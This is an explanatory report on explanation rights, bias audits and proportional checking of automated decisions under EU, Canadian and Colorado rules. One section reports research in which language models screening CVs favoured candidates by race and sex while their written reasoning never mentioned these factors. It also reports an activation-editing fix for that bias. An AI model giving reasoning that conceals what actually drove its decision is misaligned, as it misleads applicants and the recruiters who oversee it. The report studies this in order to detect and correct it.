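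A company can't withhold information just by calling it a trade secret. It must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. This arrangement is sensible because the authority or court can check the formula in private, while the customer gets an account she can use.

This right mainly concerns fully automated decisions. The same Court had widened that category in the 2023 SCHUFA case by holding that a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. But a company can still argue that a member of staff made a genuine decision and the score played only a small part.

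### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could help in those cases because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It covers most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone can ask for an explanation if a deployer relied on a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and other laws can restrict it.

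BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, but Article 86 does not state that standard. An employer might tell Ruth that a tool ranked her CV, that a recruiter looked at the ranking, and that her experience was the main consideration. If Ruth can't tell what the tool counted as experience, a court would have to decide whether the explanation is meaningful.

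Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what the accompanying instructions must contain, including the system's purpose, tested accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight measures. Some of the most useful items are conditional. The provider must report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A provider could argue that it has nothing to describe if the system lacks this ability, but the employer might then struggle to give Ruth the explanation she can claim under Article 86.

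Articles 13 and 86 have different start dates. As amended in July 2026, *Article 113* postpones the Act's main high-risk duties, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit. It does not postpone Article 86, so on the face of the text that article has applied since 2 August 2026. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk are also postponed. An employer could therefore argue that no hiring tool is legally high-risk yet and that Ruth has no claim under Article 86 until December 2027.

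### Whether explanations expose discrimination

Legislators and regulators often expect explanations to do more than help individuals. The withdrawn 2023 circular described notices of refusal as a tool for preventing and identifying discrimination. They can serve that purpose only if readers can recognise a discriminatory reason.

Proxies for protected traits are often hard to notice in an explanation. "Time at current address" looks like a reasonable factor on a decision notice, but it may penalise recent immigrants, and the recipient can't find that out from their own file. A combination of weak proxies is even harder to notice. Suppose each of 15 yes-or-no inputs is true of 60% of men and 40% of women, and the inputs are otherwise unrelated. Guessing a person's sex from one input would be right 60% of the time, while going with the majority of all 15 would be right about 79% of the time.

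In Barach's census experiment, neutralising sex, race and age group still left a wide gap between men and women. An explanation naming any of the remaining inputs, such as education or weekly hours, would seem unobjectionable.

Barach also tried using explanations to find the individual decisions that protected characteristics had changed. One measure, the share of each explanation that came from those characteristics, ranked a changed decision above an unchanged one only 26.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. It failed because it ignored how close each person was to the cut-off. Race might account for most of the explanation for an applicant far below the cut-off without affecting the result, while a tiny effect could reject someone on the borderline. Neutralising the characteristics and measuring the change in score ranked the decisions correctly 96.3% of the time, though Barach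 defined a changed decision by that same recalculation, which favours the method.

Smart Check is the clearest case of a readable model that was still biased. Its designers could see from its curves how each input affected a score, yet among applicants whose paperwork was in order, the original version flagged non-Dutch people far more often than Dutch people. To discover the bias, the city needed a bias audit of how those inputs and the resulting mistakes were distributed between groups.

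#### When explanation methods disagree

Different post-hoc explanation methods can give different reasons for the same decision by an opaque model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on models for several kinds of data, including credit records. It found that the methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, in what order, and whether each input raised or lowered the score.

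The team also interviewed 25 data scientists, and 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. In a separate online study, practitioners saw conflicting explanations of the same prediction and described how they would choose between them. In 86% of responses, they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

SHAP and a counterfactual gave different accounts of the forklift certificate because they measure different things, so their disagreement doesn't prove that either method is broken. But disagreement between methods gives a lender discretion that an applicant can't see. If one method attributes a refusal to late payments and another to the applicant's postal code, the lender can pick the explanation that is easier to defend. A regulator could reduce that discretion by making lenders choose a method and comparison group before they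 see any results.

### What a language model's reasoning leaves out

Language models can write explanations in ordinary sentences, including step-by-step reasoning before they answer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks examined whether that reasoning reveals bias in hiring. They took real information technology CVs, changed the names to signal race and sex, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination.

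With simple prompts, the warnings worked, and the racial gap in interview rates was below two percentage points in all four open models tested. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when their prompts included Meta's company description and they answered only yes or no.

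The largest gaps reached about 12 points. They consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, the same direction that Gao and colleagues found in most newer models. Removing the diversity-related phrases from Meta's description made little difference. Asking the models to reason first eliminated the racial gap, but it returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates.

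Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or sex in the written justifications, even where the gaps were statistically significant. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. The most direct test examined the 63 CVs for which its decision changed with the demographic signal, and its reasoning did not mention race or sex for any of them.

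Some of those 63 changes may have been random, in which case the reasoning omitted nothing, but random changes would not favour the same groups so consistently. If the 63 are typical, the rule of three implies that the reasoning would mention the influence in at most about 5% of such cases. A recruiter who read every explanation would have found sensible remarks about skills and experience and no reason to object.

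These models are now well over a year old, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant racial gap in more recent ones. But they used different prompts, and the main lesson from Karvonen and Marks is that small changes to a prompt can bring a gap back. An employer should therefore test the exact prompt it uses.

#### Changing the model from the inside

Because warnings were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the influence of race and sex from the four open models' activations. The procedure for race has four steps:

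1. Run the model on artificial examples that differ in the race they signal, and average its activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, with an adjustment for how much each number normally varies. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that is associated with race.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. Whenever the model reads an application, move its activations to the midpoint and leave everything else unchanged.

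As a formula, the last step is

$$v'=v-(\langle v,u\rangle-b)\,u$$

where v is the original set of activations, u is the direction, ⟨v,u⟩ measures how far v lies along it, and b is the midpoint. If applications with white names average 6 on this measure and those with Black names average 2, the edited model treats every application as a 4. The researchers applied the edit for race and sex at every layer of the model.

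The gaps usually fell below one point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to a candidate's race was membership of a college's alumni group instead of a name. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, indicated a Black candidate. Since the researchers had found the direction using other examples, this is good evidence that the models were treating the college as a sign of race and not just of academic quality.

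Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral and by 0.5 and 1.1 points for two versions of Gemma, Google's open model. The smallest Gemma's score fell by 3.7 points, which an employer might well notice.

This is probably the strongest case for interpretability in hiring, and it didn't depend on anyone reading an explanation. The method required full access to the model, which an employer renting one over the internet doesn't have. The experiment compared only Black candidates with white candidates and men with women, and the prompts had no detailed job descriptions. The edit also targets disparate treatment, so it would not stop a model from rejecting people with career gaps.

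### Errors that readable models reveal

Readable models have a better record of exposing mistakes than of exposing discrimination. In the classic example, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained an early relative of the explainable boosting machine on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die. One of the model's terms lowered the predicted risk of death for patients with asthma, because hospitals had treated them so intensively that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered asthma patients.

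Doctors could spot the error because it contradicted what they knew, and the researchers could correct that one term without retraining the rest of the model. A neural network trained on the same records could learn the same pattern with nothing to draw attention to it.

Access to a system's rules also helped people who receive home care in Arkansas. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to set their weekly hours, and Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours to 32. Lecher (2018) reports in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* that nobody could tell her why. When lawyers sued, the state had to explain the system, and the explanation revealed that the software handled diabetes incorrectly and miscoded cerebral palsy. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours. Specialists could follow the algorithm's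 rules, so the errors could have been found much earlier if the state had let anyone examine the system.

People who know which facts affected a decision can also correct any that are wrong. In a study the Federal Trade Commission reported in 2013, 1,001 consumers checked their credit reports with help. About one in five got an error corrected, and about one in twenty saw a score change by more than 25 points. A credit applicant is more likely to check for a wrongly recorded late payment if the lender's notice mentions it.

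Making a model readable doesn't guarantee that its users will notice mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Participants who saw a simple model's workings could predict its output better, but they were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. The doctors in the pneumonia study had time to examine the whole model, but a caseworker with forty files to clear is in a position closer to that of the participants estimating apartment prices. A deployer should therefore have experts review a readable model before using it, rather than leave this to staff handling individual cases.

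### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions shouldn't depend on post-hoc explanations at all. Her argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) runs roughly as follows:

1. A simple account of a complicated model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model everywhere, the deployer could use the account and discard the model.
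2. Someone relying on the account can't tell whether it is right about the person in front of them.
3. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as income or years of experience, skilled modellers can usually build a readable model that is about as accurate.
4. The opaque model therefore brings a risk of hidden error without a benefit to justify it.

The first premise is strongest against methods that build a simplified copy of the model, and weaker against counterfactuals. If a lender reruns its opaque model and confirms that it would approve Maya if she had $200 less debt, that statement is true of the model, however complicated the model is. But it leaves out every other influence on her score, and Rudin counts missing detail as a separate fault.

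Rudin supports the third premise partly by observing that many different models often predict about equally well. If the set of good models is large, it probably includes a simple one. The search for less discriminatory lending models depends on the same fact. She proposes that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs as well. A milder version would require companies to report how accurate a readable model would be, so that others could judge how much accuracy the opaque model adds.

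#### The cost in accuracy

The evidence on tabular data (records in rows and columns) mostly supports her. The pneumonia model was slightly more accurate than a random forest: it gave a patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived 85.8% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the forest. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven readable models, all built by adding up separate curves, with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets. It found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability across 68,500 training runs.

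An average over 20 datasets can't settle the matter for a particular lender, because a difference too small to show up in such a comparison could still be expensive across a large portfolio. Opaque models are also improving. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables. On classification tasks with up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. If that advantage holds for credit or welfare records, deployers will have a better argument for opacity than they had in 2019. Rudin's milder proposal would require them to demonstrate the advantage on their own data.

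Her argument is harder to apply to CVs and claimants' letters, because a scorecard can't process free text and a language model has billions of weights. One compromise is to make the language model work through named concepts. The system in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) scores a text on a list of concepts, then adds up those scores with visible weights. It was competitive with ordinary models at classifying texts such as reviews and news articles. Screening CVs is more difficult, and a concept such as "leadership" could itself be a proxy for sex.

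An employer could also limit the language model to extracting facts. The model would fill in a form with Ruth's jobs, dates and certificates, Ruth would check it, and a scorecard would calculate her score from it. If the model mistakenly recorded that she left her current job in 2019, she could correct the date before she lost any points. The employer would lose whatever the model might have learned from the rest of her CV. To find out whether that matters, the employer would have to compare both versions' scores with how well the people it hired did the job, and it would have no such results for the people it turned away.

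## How the scope of checking should rise with the stakes

A small employer makes too few hires to learn much from a comparison like that, while a national lender has enough customers to compare two models every month. Under the principle of proportionality, the depth of checking should match the harm a system could do, so the employer can do less than the lender. But someone has to estimate that harm, usually before knowing how well the system works, and then decide which checks should increase with it.

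Three hypothetical systems have very different stakes. A small firm rents a CV ranker for about 300 applicants a year and interviews only the highest-ranked. A national lender uses a credit model on 500,000 loan applications a year. A welfare agency uses an automated system to screen 80,000 claims a year for fraud, and caseworkers can suspend a flagged claimant's payments while they investigate.

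### What makes the stakes high

Severity is how much a wrong result harms the person, and reversibility is how far anyone can undo that harm. A borrower who is wrongly refused can try another lender the next day, but a claimant who is evicted while her benefits are wrongly suspended does not get her home back when the agency repays her. The number of people affected matters because a model repeats its faults. Their vulnerability matters because the same loss hurts some people more than others. For example, a week without money, which would inconvenience someone with savings, is an emergency for someone who has none.

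The weight of the output is how much it influences the decision. The law firm Ropes & Gray gives the example of a tool that scores 500 CVs overnight and produces a shortlist of ten. A manager glances at the list and invites all ten to interview. Even if she had read those ten CVs closely, the tool alone would have determined the outcome for the other 490 applicants.

The chance of correction is the share of wrong decisions that an appeal puts right before the damage is done. It depends on whether people know an AI system was involved, get a reason for the decision that they can use, and have time to object.

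### A simple estimate of expected harm

Multiplying these components gives a rough figure for a system's expected harm in a year:

$$H=N\times e\times w\times(1-c)\times L$$

N is the number of people the system assesses, e is the share it wrongly marks down, w is the chance that the organisation acts on a wrong result, and c is the chance that an appeal corrects it in time. L is the average loss to each person whose case nobody corrects. Reversibility affects L, because a lasting loss costs more. These figures for the three systems are invented:

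| | CV ranker | Credit model | Welfare flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assessed (N) | 300 | 500,000 | 80,000 |
| Wrongly marked down (e) | 10% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Organisation acts on it (w) | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Corrected in time (c) | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| People harmed | 30 | 6,000 | 200 |
| Average loss (L) | $500 | $200 | $6,000 |
| Expected harm (H) | $15,000 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

The average loss to a job applicant is low because most of the 30 would not have got the job anyway.

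The credit model and the welfare flag have the same expected harm, but the credit model costs 6,000 people $200 each, while the flag costs 200 people $6,000 each. Most borrowers can absorb a $200 loss, but someone on benefits who loses $6,000 may lose her home. An analyst could count each dollar a claimant loses as three, which would raise the flag's total from $1.2 million to $3.6 million, but the choice of three is a moral judgement that can't be derived from the formula. The total also wouldn't change if all 200 claimants belonged to one ethnic minority.

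Using averages can also understate the total loss, because the people with the most to lose may be the least able to appeal. Suppose the agency wrongly suspends payments to 400 people. Half of them stand to lose $2,000 and have an 80% chance of winning an appeal in time, while the other half stand to lose $10,000 and have a 20% chance. The average loss is still $6,000 and the average chance of winning in time is 50%, so the formula still gives $1.2 million. Calculating the loss for each half separately and adding the results gives $1.68 million.

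Multiplying the severity of a possible harm by the number of people affected is useful for comparing similar systems, but it is a poor basis for exempting a system from checks. A system that could cause one person to lose her home or months of income needs a minimum level of checking, however few people it assesses.

### Europe's list of high-risk uses

Laws rarely base requirements on estimates of expected harm. The EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by purpose. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a system can qualify as high-risk by being part of a regulated product or by falling within one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include employment and essential services such as credit and public benefits. Providers of high-risk systems have broadly the same duties on risk management, testing, documentation and human oversight, whether the customer is a firm with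 300 applicants or a bank with 500,000.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, for example by predicting their work performance or finances. The CV ranker and the credit model therefore don't qualify, but software that only converts CVs into a standard format might. That software could still do harm, as when a parser recorded the wrong end date for Ruth's job. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines extend the rules to interconnected systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, so the rules may still cover a converter that feeds a ranker.

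A system can still be high-risk when a person makes the final decision. Angene (2026) notes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a hiring tool may qualify if it materially influences that decision. This fits the example of the 490 applicants nobody looked at.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of credit-scoring and certain insurance systems. They must describe whom the system will affect, the specific risks to those people, the human oversight, and what they will do if the risks materialise. The lender and the welfare agency would have to do this, but the small firm would not.

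#### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027, mainly because delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission had proposed linking the start to the readiness of standards and other support, but the final text sets fixed dates (A&O Shearman, 2026).

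New York required audits before auditors had agreed on basic methods, and its experience is a reasonable argument for waiting. But the delay is sixteen months whatever the stakes, and older systems get longer. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered by the Act only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. A welfare agency could therefore use an old fraud-flagging system for nearly four more years without meeting the high-risk requirements, although claimants depend on the decision more than most job applicants do. Cooley gives 2030 as the deadline for public authorities' systems generally, but the Commission mentions it only for systems already in use.

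The regulation also uses "proportionality" to mean matching duties to a company's resources rather than to the harm its system could do. It extends some relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones, because they too struggle with administrative burdens. The two kinds of proportionality can conflict when a small vendor sells a tool that hundreds of employers use.

### Canada's four impact levels

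Canada's federal government estimates the stakes with a questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete it before they put a system into use. The questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions on risk, worth up to 169 points, and the percentage score places the system in one of four levels. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV everything above that.

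The duties rise with the level. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the government amended the directive in June 2025. The duties in this table follow the wording proposed in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
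| Explanation | General account on a website | Also individual reasons for a refusal | Same as II | Same as II |
| Human involvement | The system can decide | The system can decide | A person makes the final decision | Same as III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

Because the tool adds up points from all areas, a system with the worst possible score on decision and impact can still be rated only Level II. Those questions carry at most 60 of the 169 points (36%), while questions about data carry 55. The system would need about 25 more points from other areas to reach Level III. Good safeguards can also lower the level. If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for mitigation, the tool deducts 15% from the system's risk score. A score of 90 (53%, Level III) becomes 76.5 (45%, Level II), and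 the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision.

The directive makes testing for bias and monitoring results baseline duties at every level, so it doesn't say how much more testing a Level IV system needs. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on the directive recalled that departments wanted to know what standard they had to meet, and that nobody had developed one.

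Canada's directive on automated decision-making applies even when an official makes the decision with a system's help, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, but it covers only federal institutions. Canada has no general AI law. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) reports that a privacy bill introduced in June 2026 deliberately omits AI, though it would impose some duties on users of automated decision systems.

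### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, assess high-risk systems every year and maintain a risk management programme, but it never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the act was due to start on 30 June 2026, but that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April after a legal challenge. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, which had broad bipartisan support according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

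The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers a tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in a consequential decision and affects the result. This is broader than New York's test, which can let a score escape an audit if another criterion carries more weight. Colorado deployers must:

1. Tell people beforehand that they use such a tool. A prominent public notice is enough.
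2. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and explain how to get more information.
3. On request, explain how to correct wrong personal data.
4. On request, offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The reviewer must look at the available evidence, have access to the main factors behind the output and be able to overturn the decision. The applicant has weaker rights. She must be told what role the tool played, but the statute doesn't expressly entitle her to the main reasons for her score, and her right to corrections doesn't cover predictions or scores. The state attorney general must write more detailed rules by the start date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law.

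#### For and against the change

In *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe the objections that led to the repeal. Companies argued that the 2024 act was unworkable, would slow innovation and would burden small businesses most. The Trump administration argued that state duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination harm American competitiveness and push developers into decisions based on race and sex. The new duties are cheaper, and they are easier to verify because an inspector can see whether a company posted a notice, while people can disagree about whether it took reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

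The main drawback is that Colorado no longer requires anyone to look for group disparities. An applicant rejected by Ruth's tool would learn that software had ranked her, but not that it ranked women lower than men. Human review might reverse her rejection, but it wouldn't fix the model or help applicants who don't request a review.

Discrimination law fills part of this gap. The statute preserves claims under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, divides fault between vendor and deployer, and voids contract terms that would shift one party's liability for its own discrimination to the other. A vendor that may have to pay damages has a reason to test its product. But only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the legislature budgeted $46,190 for this in 2026–27, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

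The three schemes would treat the example systems very differently:

| | EU, from December 2027 | Canada's directive | Colorado, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV ranker | High-risk | Outside it | Notice, description and review |
| Credit model | High-risk, with an Article 27 assessment | Outside it | The same, though a federal credit notice may count |
| Welfare flag | Probably high-risk, with an Article 27 assessment | Level set by score, if the agency is federal | Possibly excluded as fraud prevention |

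Colorado's exclusion covers activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention, including identity checks and legally required monitoring. If courts read it broadly, fraud-prevention systems would be subject to the fewest requirements, even though they can do the most damage to one person.

### Why checking should rise with the stakes

The economic argument for proportionality has four premises:

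1. Checking uses money, expert time and people's private data, so nobody can check every system as deeply as possible.
2. A fault that goes unnoticed does more harm when the stakes are higher.
3. Deeper checking makes it more likely that someone finds the fault.
4. When someone finds a fault, the deployer usually fixes it or stops using the system.

If all four hold, a given amount of checking prevents more harm when the stakes are higher, so that is where most of it should go. The benefit of a check in a year is roughly

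$$\text{harm prevented}=p\times d\times f\times A$$

where p is the chance that the system has a serious fault, d is the chance that the check finds it, f is the chance that the deployer then fixes it, and A is the harm the fault does in a year.

Suppose a fault would account for half the credit model's expected harm, or $600,000. If p is 40%, d is 70% and f is 80%, an audit prevents about $134,000 of harm and is worth doing if it costs $100,000. For the small firm's CV ranker, half the expected harm is $7,500, so the same audit would prevent less than $1,700 of harm.

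The first two premises are hard to dispute. The premise about depth holds only if the check suits the fault. A bigger bias audit, for example, is no more likely to reveal that a parser misreads two-column CVs. The premise about fixing faults depends on the law. If the lender could publish a bad result and carry on, f might be 20%, and the audit would prevent only about $34,000. A rule that requires more audits for high-stakes systems, but doesn't require anyone to act on the results, may therefore waste most of the money.

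A different argument starts from what each person is owed. The Canadian directive notes that, in administrative law, the procedural fairness a decision requires depends on its significance and its effect on rights and interests. On this view, a claimant who may lose her income deserves reasons and a hearing even if the system has assessed only ten people. The EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, similarly wants human oversight to be more formal and robust where the risk to people is high.

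Different checks should increase with different aspects of the stakes. Spending on bias audits, which look for patterns across many decisions, should depend mainly on how many people the system affects. The quality of the explanation and appeal should depend mainly on how much one person could lose. Adversarial testing should depend most on the worst plausible failure. A single score for the stakes, such as Canada's, cannot show that a system needs an excellent appeal process but only a modest audit.

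### Four objections

#### Nobody knows the stakes before checking

The expected-harm formula needs the error rate, which the checks are supposed to find. Arkansas officials would not have called their home-care algorithm dangerous before lawyers found that it miscoded cerebral palsy. Canada's tool makes this problem worse by instructing departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one. A project that scores 80 points this way is at 47%, which is Level II, but the questions it couldn't answer could add 10 points and take it to 53%, which is Level III.

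The best approach is to classify systems by what an agency can know before testing the software's accuracy, such as how many people it will assess, how much money they could lose and how long an appeal takes. If the agency doesn't know an answer, it should give that question the highest risk score until it has evidence. It can also run a few cheap tests on every system and investigate further if any fail. Canada's requirement to repeat the assessment before launch, and again when the system changes, also helps because the agency will know more by then.

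#### Deployers and vendors classify their own systems

An organisation that can save money by finding its own system harmless has an incentive to do so. In the EU, the provider decides whether its system is high-risk, and national authorities supervise that decision. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a vendor can't avoid the high-risk classification in the most obvious way, by excluding hiring in its terms of service while marketing the product to recruiters.

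A provider that relies on the Article 6(3) exemption must also document its reasoning and register the system in a public database (Secure Privacy, 2026). The Commission wanted to drop the registration duty, but Cooley reports that lawmakers kept it in a simpler form. The database allows outsiders to question an exemption, but it won't list a system if the provider decides that Annex III doesn't cover it.

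The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* has reviewers start by verifying the department's answers and the system's impact level. But Level I systems don't need a review, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I also avoids the review that would have checked the score. Regulators could catch such errors by inspecting a random sample of the systems that organisations have classified as low-risk or outside the rules.

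#### Small deployers lack the numbers

The small firm gets about 50 applicants for each vacancy, so its impact ratios would mostly reflect chance. A mandatory audit would produce a certificate with almost no information. But excusing the firm entirely would leave its applicants with less protection than people who apply to a large company, although missing out on a job harms them just as much.

Only the bias audit needs large numbers of real applicants. A firm with few applicants can still resubmit twenty old applications under different names, test the tool on an awkward CV format and give rejected applicants the facts that the tool extracted about them. For the bias audit, the vendor can pool data on similar jobs from many customers, provided they use the same model in much the same way. Pooling doesn't work for a small firm that builds or heavily customises its own tool, because no other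 customer's results would apply. Such a firm should use a simple model that an expert can read in an afternoon.

#### Minor systems add up

A ranker used by one small firm has an expected harm of $15,000, too little to justify a serious audit. If 400 similar firms rent the same ranker, the total expected harm is $6 million, five times that of the lender's model, and the same fault may affect the same person at several firms. Measuring the stakes separately for each firm would not lead to a serious audit.

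The answer is to calculate a model's stakes across all its customers. A fault responsible for half of the $6 million would do $3 million of harm a year. Under the same assumptions as before, a $100,000 audit would prevent about $670,000 of that and cost each firm $250. The EU's approach suits this case fairly well because most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider. Colorado requires vendors to give customers documentation about risks and limitations, but not to test for group disparities. Regulators would still have trouble with faults shared by vendors that built on the same language model, since no single vendor's total would reveal the scale.

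### A concrete scope for each system

The following scheme illustrates how these replies apply to the three systems. It does not describe legal requirements, and the thresholds are judgements that a deployer should settle before seeing any results.

| | CV ranker at a small firm | National credit model | Welfare fraud flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit unit | Similar jobs across the vendor's customers | Each loan product and model version | Each benefit and type of claim |
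| Measures | Impact ratio at the real shortlist size, with its confidence interval | Gaps in approvals and prices; estimated wrongful refusals | False positive rate, false discovery rate and suspended payments, by group |
| Adversarial tests | Name swaps, career gaps, odd layouts, hidden text | Neighbourhood swaps, worst-treated subgroups, manipulation | Missing fields, date formats, irregular earnings |
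| Explanation | Facts the tool extracted and the main reasons | Main reasons and a verified counterfactual | The facts in doubt and how to correct them, before payments stop |
| Auditor's access | Vendor's records and queries to the live version | Records, model internals and staff | The same, with a right to publish |
| Frequency | Yearly and after major updates; a short test for each new kind of job | Quarterly monitoring; full audit yearly and after retraining | Trial before launch, monthly for a year, then quarterly |
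| Finding that stops use | Ratio clearly below 0.8 without evidence that the score predicts good work | Changing only a sign of group membership repeatedly reverses decisions | Flags find problems no more often than random checks |

#### The CV ranker

The vendor does most of the checking here because it has the data and can spread the cost across its customers. Its auditor compares warehouse jobs only with other warehouse jobs, and only at customers that shortlist a similar share of applicants. The checks don't include error rates because no one knows which rejected applicants would have done well.

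The firm's share of the checking takes perhaps a day. Before using the ranker for a new kind of job, the firm tests it with swapped names and odd layouts, using the firm's own settings. "Clearly below 0.8" means that the whole confidence interval is below 0.8, so the firm doesn't have to abandon a sound tool because of a few unlucky results. The rule can be fairly strict because the firm can easily stop using the ranker and have a person read the 50 CVs per vacancy instead.

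#### The credit model

With half a million applicants, the lender can detect gaps of around one percentage point if it knows everyone's group. If it has to estimate race, it should report the range of results from several methods. It should also approve a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, perhaps 1,000 a year with low loan limits, to estimate how often it wrongly refuses people.

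A lender can't easily switch off its only credit model, so most findings should lead to a replacement. Before searching for a less discriminatory alternative, the lender sets the largest loss of accuracy it will accept. The drop in accuracy it already tolerates before retraining a model is a sensible starting point. If a candidate stays within that limit and narrows the gap between groups on new data, the lender adopts it.

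A lender would suspend its model immediately if, for example, changing an applicant's address to a mostly white neighbourhood turned refusals into approvals while her finances stayed the same. It would then return to its previous model, if that model passes the same test. European banks could reuse some existing work. DLA Piper (2026) notes that they already face stringent rules on such models and that fitting the AI Act on top of those rules is a key challenge.

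#### The welfare flag

The flag is applied to fewer people than the credit model but gets the closest scrutiny, because each mistake can be so damaging. The agency checks a random sample of about 1,000 unflagged claims a year to estimate the false positive rate. It should use its own records for these checks where possible, since even a random check can worry an honest claimant. The stopping rule uses the same sample for comparison.

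Beating random checks is a weak standard, since most flags could still be wrong. The agency therefore also needs a limit on group differences. For example, it could require that honest claimants in any large group lose payments at no more than twice the overall rate. If the flag breaches that limit, the agency should stop suspending payments because of a flag while it investigates.

Returning to the old process may not be safer, since Amsterdam's caseworkers were also biased. An agency that stops using its fraud flag might do better to select claims at random until it has a fairer method. Random selection finds less fraud, but it gives every claimant the same chance of being checked.

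Changing how the agency uses the flag may do more good than any of these checks. If the agency kept paying most flagged people while caseworkers investigated, the share of wrong flags that lead to a suspension might fall from 20% to 5%. The number of people harmed would then drop from 200 to 50, and the expected harm from $1.2 million to $300,000, with no change to the model. The agency would lose some money by paying fraudulent claimants for a few more weeks, but it can estimate that loss from its own records before deciding.
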